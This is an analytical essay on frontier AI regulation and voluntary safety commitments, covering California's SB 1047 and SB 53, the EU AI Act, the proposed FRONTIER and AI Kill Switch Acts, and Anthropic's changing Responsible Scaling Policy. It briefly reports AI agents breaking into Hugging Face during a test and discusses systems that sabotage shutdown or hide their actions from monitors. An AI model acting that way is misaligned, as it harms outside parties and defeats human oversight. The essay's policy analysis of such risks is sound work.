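Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In 2024 no company had publicly disclosed a model large enough to meet the main threshold. The bill's stated aim, as quoted by Druzin and colleagues, concerned models "so advanced that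 they are not yet known to exist".

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight. Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

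- protect it against theft and misuse;
- build in the ability to shut it down completely;
- write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy.

Before releasing the model, the developer would have to test whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, and employees who reported dangers would have legal protection. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

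The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was the strictest provision. The developer made the first decision about whether a model could be released, so the ban was not a licensing requirement. But if the developer decided carelessly and people died, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

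Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. The company had argued in July that the state should punish companies for bad outcomes rather than enforce detailed rules before any harm occurred. He dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and criminal penalties for lying to it. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity in advance, but in most cases could seek financial penalties only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

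After these changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, citing catastrophic risk, and so did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign. They warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and easier access to biological weapons, and they thought the companies could feasibly test for such dangers and guard against them. Wiener added that the large developers had already promised to test their models for safety, and that the bill would hold them to that promise.

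OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its engineers lived, and that he too would prefer a federal law but Congress had not passed one. Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li worried that developers might avoid publishing open models, since they cannot recall a model once it is published and could be liable for what strangers did with it. The amendments partly addressed this objection by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent over $10 million modifying a model, and by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, who called it well-intentioned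 but ill informed.

Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions but not to a smaller system that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on more evidence about what the systems could do.

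His first objection has some force, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. But new abilities generally appear in the largest models before they reach cheaper ones, so the largest models are still the right place for a law to start. The second objection reflects a deeper disagreement about where the danger lies. If it lies in what people do with AI, legislators can regulate the hospitals, banks and employers that use it, but if it lies in losing control of AI, the rules have to apply before anyone uses the system. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the main model involved had any customers.

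### From safety to transparency

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group on frontier AI policy. The group's June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection and some outside checking, on the principle of "trust but verify". Wiener based SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on the report, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing the earlier one.

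SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also summarise for the state the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Wiener kept the protection for whistleblowers but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the checks on customers of computing clusters. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies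 that spend billions on a single data centre.

The argument for the law changed along with its duties. Wiener had defended SB 1047 as a way to stop a company from releasing something catastrophic. For SB 53, he and Newsom stressed that the public should know what companies were doing and that California could protect people without holding back its industry. Legislators can support disclosure without believing that AI might kill everyone, so more of them could vote for it. Disclosure also threatens companies' business much less, because they still decide whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the long negotiation that had preceded its lukewarm letter on SB 1047.

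When a transparency law requires a company to follow its published plan, the attorney general can fine the company for breaking what used to be a voluntary promise. But the company still writes the plan, and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because a vague plan is easier to follow than a strict one, a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the plan vague.

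New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took a similar course. The legislature voted in June 2025 to forbid releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier developers, a requirement California had abandoned.

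The European Union imposes the broadest enforceable duties. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and regulates many ordinary uses of AI. Since August 2025 it has also put duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable those powers began in August 2026, too recently to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

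Druzin and colleagues are right that the Act's text does not directly confront human extinction, but the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. European regulators can therefore address one possible cause of extinction without agreeing on how likely extinction is. The American definitions of catastrophe, which set thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, have the same advantage, but they also put a disaster that insurers could cover in the same category as human extinction.

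### What the 2026 bills would compel

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, days after the news of the Hugging Face break-in. Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest regulation of the industry yet proposed at federal level. Under the bill, the duties grow with the size of the developer, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

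- **Every frontier developer**, meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations, would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual audit of whether they had followed it.
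- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending, would also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safeguards continuously.

The annual auditor checks only whether a company follows its plan, so a company that faithfully follows a poor plan can pass. The verification organisation must continuously assess whether the plan is good enough, and may inspect unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 90 days, and renew the order only after making a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

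Two features could weaken this arrangement. The first is that a developer chooses and pays its own verification organisation, so a lenient one may attract more clients, much as credit-rating agencies gave generous ratings to the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. The sponsors evidently saw this problem, because congressional auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry. The second is the test of adequate safeguards, which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure cancer could use this test to defend a considerable risk.

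Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise that the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, chose and her office published. Several supporters quoted there still asked for changes. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

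Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, covers cases where prevention has failed. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the company, rather than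 officials, would carry out the order, which would have to be proportionate to the danger. Officials might first tell a company to block certain users or disable a single capability. They could issue an order if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended, or if its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million in damage.

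The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that made it famous. Anadolu Agency notes that the emergency powers generally concern behaviour outside controlled tests, and the break-in began in a controlled test. The bill also covers companies that offer a system to outside customers and earn at least $500 million a year from it, but the break-in came mainly from an unreleased model that earned nothing. The FRONTIER Act would handle this case better because its emergency orders extend to development and internal use. Neither a company nor a government could switch off copies of a model that outsiders had already downloaded or stolen.

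The two bills also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the Secretary of Commerce. Lieu and Moran's bill would give a similar power to Homeland Security. If Congress wanted both bills, it would have to decide which department was in charge.

| | Whom it covers | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? | Largest penalties |
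|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Reasonable care against critical harm; shutdown capability; yearly audits | Yes, through a court | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| **SB 53** (signed 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
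| **EU AI Act** (models with systemic risk) | Models presumed to qualify above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Yes, the Commission can | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| **FRONTIER Act** (proposed) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Reports, safety framework, audits, continuous assessment | Yes, Commerce can, for renewable periods | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order |
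| **AI Kill Switch Act** (proposed) | Systems costing over $100 million in computation and earning $500 million a year | Keep the ability to shut systems down; obey emergency orders | Yes, Homeland Security can | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |

Other members of Congress prefer lawsuits to inspections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and another by Trahan, under which operators and developers of AI agents could be liable for hacking incidents. Liability gives companies a reason to find out which safeguards work, so regulators need not predict this themselves. But a lawsuit compensates victims only after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Hinton fears.

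### Who may make the rules

Since 2025 the technology industry and the Trump administration have wanted Congress to preempt state laws on AI. In May of that year House Republicans put a clause into Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Its defenders said that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that China would gain from the confusion. Critics answered that Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state laws it would suspend, which included protections for children and for artists whose voices AI can copy.

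In the Senate, the Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a shorter, five-year version, but Blackburn abandoned the deal and moved to delete the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it in July 2025, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for deletion once the compromise had collapsed, and many of his colleagues kept looking for another way to preempt state laws. The vote is better evidence that few senators would defend a freeze on state laws with nothing to replace them.

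A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. The administration's effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

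In February 2026 the White House also applied pressure directly, telling the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, which required safety plans and incident reports, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Many factors affect a primary, so the result shows only that his dispute with the White House did not prevent him from winning.

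Obernolte and Trahan then proposed federal safety rules for large developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. Under their discussion draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American AI Act, states could still regulate how people use models. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, said restricting the states was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers warned that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge state laws well beyond its intended scope.

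The sponsors narrowed the freeze for the FRONTIER Act. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but they would keep their laws on children, the use of AI and most other subjects. The clause still targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill was better but still needed major changes. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules, and departments often miss such deadlines.

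Trahan's revision of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum rather than a maximum, so that states could keep stricter laws. This removes the main objection of safety advocates and state politicians, but also much of what the other side would have gained. A company that must meet a federal minimum and then stricter rules in California and New York still faces the patchwork of laws that the bill's Republican sponsors wanted to end. That may be why Obernolte has not agreed to the revision.

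AP reported on 4 December 2026 that members of Congress had still not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Wiener, who will join the House as one of them, has plans for independently verified safety standards and fines. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and he prefers the voluntary accord he signed with technology executives in September.

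### Objections to regulating now

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the AI Kill Switch Act premature. He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that, by most accounts, a system had received an instruction, carried it out and found security flaws on the way, and that this did not show the government needed emergency powers. Early rules can fix the wrong assumptions in place, but the philosopher David Collingridge described the danger of waiting in 1980. People can easily change a technology while they know little about its effects, but by the time they know more, too much depends on it. Incident reports and audits are a reasonable response to both problems because they produce evidence while the technology is still developing. This argument is weaker for rules that prescribe a particular safeguard.

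Thierer uses drones to illustrate the harm regulation can do. He says that American regulators required years of approvals while China took a more permissive approach and came to dominate the market, and that drones deliver blood to remote villages in Africa but not in the United States. China also had cheaper manufacturing, so regulation explains only part of its lead. American drone makers were mostly small and had to wait for permission. By contrast, the heavier duties of the FRONTIER Act would fall on companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and they could release a model without approval unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophe.

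A cruder intervention can be far more disruptive. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. American officials can therefore already stop a model without a dedicated law or the hearing and time limits that the FRONTIER Act would impose.

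Whether regulation favours large firms depends on its form. The fear in 2023 was that a general licence would require a start-up to have a compliance department before it had a product. Thresholds shift most of the burden to large firms, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, defends it because small innovators would escape its paperwork. Large firms could still benefit. They are likely to supply most of the expertise when officials write the minimum requirements, and companies that build on their models may trust an audited supplier more than an unaudited one. A single national standard also most benefits firms that operate in every state, which suggests that regulatory capture is more likely in the preemption clause than in the audit rules.

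Thierer also fears a false baseline of safety, in which companies do what the law requires and stop competing to do better. This is plausible where the law only requires documents, as SB 53 does, but less so where an outsider judges the results. It also holds only if companies were already competing on safety.

His most serious objection is that a government that can shut down an information system can silence speech. Congress abandoned a proposed "internet kill switch" after 2010 partly for that reason. Lieu and Moran require orders to be proportionate and let a company challenge them in court, but the company must obey in the meantime, and a week-long shutdown during an election could do its harm before a judge reviewed the case. The FRONTIER Act protects better against this because its orders expire and the government has to prove its case.

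People who want a moratorium object that this kind of regulation is too weak. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model only after finding a present or impending risk, and a system that is gradually slipping out of control may give no sign of it until late. Much of the evidence would come from the developer's own records and from a verifier it pays. If training the model is itself the dangerous step, an order issued after the first alarming test would be too late.

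## The case for self-governance: company pledges and safety policies

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American law required a frontier developer to have a plan for preventing a catastrophe, and the only plans were those that companies had written for themselves. Some supporters of self-governance, Trump among them, are content with these voluntary plans. Others see them as a start. METR, which helped devise the best-known kind, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that good policies, if widely adopted, would make a catastrophe much less likely, but that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

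### What companies can do that legislators cannot

Developers know their own systems best. They can test a model before outsiders know it exists, read its logs and compare it with earlier versions. A government inspector would need their help to do the same. Developers don't always use this advantage, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in show.

Companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic revised its safety policy four times between April and July 2026, and twice corrected its description of the point at which AI takes over AI research, because the earlier wording had not captured its concern. California, by contrast, took more than a year and a half to go from introducing SB 1047 to signing its weaker successor.

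The third argument is that voluntary practice makes it easier to legislate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that policymakers care so much about feasibility that they will much more readily require what developers already do. There is some evidence for this. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all require developers to write frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), trace those laws to the frameworks that Anthropic and 11 other companies had adopted. But legislators mostly copied the duty to have a plan, and Karnofsky concedes that regulation has not come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards or a halt under stated conditions.

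### How a conditional safety policy works

In a conditional policy, a company promises to add specific safeguards or stop if a model can do specific dangerous things. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, with advice from the group that became METR.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models by their dangerous abilities into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put a chess program at level 1 and Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3, or ASL-3, if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths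 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's tests for self-copying set the ASL-3 threshold at a 50 per cent success rate across a list of tasks. Because a finished model often improves with a little extra work, Anthropic would also count a model as ASL-3 if further training or better tools, costing less than 1 per cent of the original training, would bring it to the threshold. The company promised to look for warning signs early enough to act before a model reached that point.

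Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures governed whether Anthropic could train and store a model. At ASL-3, security had to make theft by criminals unlikely, and even a state should need to spend heavily to steal the model. Deployment measures governed the model's use. Anthropic would not release an ASL-3 model until experts had tried hard to get help from it with causing a catastrophe and failed.

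Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release if the safeguards were not ready. It had not yet written the safeguards for level 4, but promised to define that level before training a level 3 model. It admitted that it was building the aeroplane while flying it. A participant in the online discussion *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* called the policy an IOU on the most important questions.

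Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer make a good case that the model's risk was low, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without the policy, because the work needed many busy teams to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product, someone had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky is defending his own employer, and nobody can check what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Still, this is the best-documented case of a voluntary policy changing what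 a company did.

### "Pauses done right"

Because the policy included a rule for stopping, some supporters presented it as a better version of what the pause campaign wanted. Evan Hubinger, who had helped to draft it, made this argument a few weeks later in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has a condition in mind for ending it. Hubinger advised writing that condition into company policies and then into law, because a call for a "pause" left unclear what a laboratory or a government should do.

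His plan depended on the difference between two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation checks whether a model could do something if it tried, and he thought developers could already run these reliably with careful engineering. A safety evaluation checks whether the model would try, and nobody knew how to do that well. Companies would therefore start by promising to halt if a model showed dangerous capabilities, and governments would then make those promises compulsory. Before a model became able to seize control, researchers would have to understand its internal workings well enough to show that it was safe. If they could not, the law would block any larger model until they could.

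Hubinger also thought the plan would be easier to win support for than an immediate pause, partly because, like a ban on superintelligence, it would require companies to give up only models they had not yet built. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can agree to the condition, since they expect never to reach it. And if 80 per cent of developers have accepted a standard while the rest continue without it, governments can require the rest to meet the same standard.

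Readers who replied beneath Hubinger's post made several objections:

- Tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, so a company could pass all of them and still meet a danger that nobody foresaw. Hubinger agreed, and said this was why the last test had to be one of understanding.
- Hubinger assumed that dangerous abilities rise together, so that measuring any of them would do. But a company that has to pass a test may train away the particular ability the test measures and leave its neighbours in place.
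- Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, a test of a finished model may come too late.
- Policymakers might mistake a respectable-looking policy for an adequate one, and see less need for a law.

Others defended the March 2023 letter. Their condition was that scientists should understand how to build such systems without a large risk of extinction, which nobody could yet turn into a benchmark. Hubinger thought this made the demand too vague to act on, while his critics saw it as the reason to stop before a benchmark existed. They argued that a policy requiring a measurable trigger would favour whatever was easy to measure. I find the critics' logic stronger on this point, though they had no answer to the complaint that no government was listening.

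The plan also depended on government action. In a comment added in early 2025, one reader judged that voluntary policies were not pauses done right, although policies enforced through international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan. In October 2023, however, Amodei was already presenting the voluntary version as a middle way. In podcast remarks quoted beneath Hubinger's post, he called pausing an extreme position that made little sense to him.

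### The White House and Seoul commitments

The first joint pledge came two months before Anthropic's policy. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. These included testing new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, letting outsiders take part in the testing, protecting unreleased models from theft and publishing reports on what their models could do. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and none required a halt. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.

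Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the study measures how far outsiders can check the promises more than how far companies kept them. Poor disclosure is nearly as damaging as broken promises when a pledge relies on public pressure, because people can't punish a company for a breach they don't know about.

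The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to a conditional pause. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. Four more companies signed later, but Williams and Freund counted only 12 companies with a framework by early 2026.

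*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify which capabilities would make them pause, although specifying those capabilities was a central part of what they had promised in Seoul. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have closed many of the gaps without much technical difficulty.

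For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025, outside experts graded the conduct of seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The results call for some caution because the institute chose the indicators and campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the ranking is fairly close to what less committed observers would expect.

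The pledges also led to disputes that nobody had the authority to settle. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing full safety information at the same time. Google said it had honoured the commitments.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and gave up the general promise to pause. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the account by Williams and Freund show that the company had been loosening the policy for some time.

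| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| **1.0** (September 2023) | Anthropic will pause or delay if safeguards lag, with an exception for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival |
| **2.0** (October 2024) | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| **2.1** (March 2025) | It no longer promises to define each level's tests before it reaches the level below |
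| **2.2** (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| **3.0** (February 2026) | It will delay only under certain competitive conditions |

Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic said that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and that a few employees able to steal the model added little to it. That may well be right, but a company that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it will look as if it had failed the old one. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the day of the release.

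Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally.

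Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match them. Neither duty applies in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation in which people worry most about a catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

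Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the US government had lost interest in safety rules. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards for later levels, since RAND, a research institute, had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable states was not currently possible. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

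Karnofsky added that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop, which would have badly hurt the company and done little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think anyone made an unreasonable call. Anthropic removed the requirement to stop so that its staff could judge honestly, but it could also have kept the requirement and let someone else judge the models.

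Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and he blames Anthropic for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic's own documents supported that impression. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic had called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. As late as May 2025, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. One reader of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees telling him that he should absolutely hold the company to the commitment.

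Even critics gave Anthropic some credit for weakening its commitments openly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that breaking them officially now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their main worry was that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports.

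### The accord of September 2026 and Hassabis's standards body

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. AP reports that the accord did not rule out later regulation, while Trump encouraged what he called "self-policing" by the industry.

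The 2023 commitments covered what companies would test and disclose. The accord deals more with how they organise themselves, and outside auditors could eventually provide the checking that the earlier pledges lacked. As with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, much depends on who picks the auditors, and also on whether they may publish their findings.

Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026 to work on the governance of advanced AI. He and his team have been developing a more permanent institution, a partnership between government and industry that would set safety standards. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, objects in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* (2026) that this body would give AI companies too much influence over how their overseer is run and funded. She argues that companies that profit from a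 product should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. She also asks whether American antitrust law would let the largest firms in a market agree to hold back their products, a problem for any joint pledge without government backing.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority already does something like this for American stockbrokers. It is a private body that brokers pay for, and it writes rules, inspects firms and fines them. But nearly every broker dealing with the public has to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. An AI standards body that companies could leave at will would be much weaker.

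### Whether a pledge restrains a company that can rewrite it

Anthropic's record suggests that such a pledge does restrain a company, but only while the sacrifice is moderate. Anthropic accepted expensive classifiers and annoyed customers to meet the ASL-3 standard. But it dropped the requirements that might have stopped it from training new models, and did so before they fell due. Karnofsky thinks that most of the policy's force came from the embarrassment of missing a public goal. Embarrassment can outweigh a moderate expense, but it is less likely to outweigh falling behind in a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

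Research on the chemical industry supports the same conclusion. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical makers set up a safety programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no penalties for members who ignored it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. The parallel with AI is loose, because dirtier companies may have joined to help their reputations, and because AI developers are few and closely watched.

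Defenders reply that a rule no rival follows may make the world less safe. They argue that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful developers, and loses both the advanced models it needs for safety research and its influence on customers and governments. Karnofsky objects to one company pausing alone because he believes that some competitors close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. He does not oppose pausing in general, and in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, he thought it plausible that the world should spend decades pausing or advancing in small steps.

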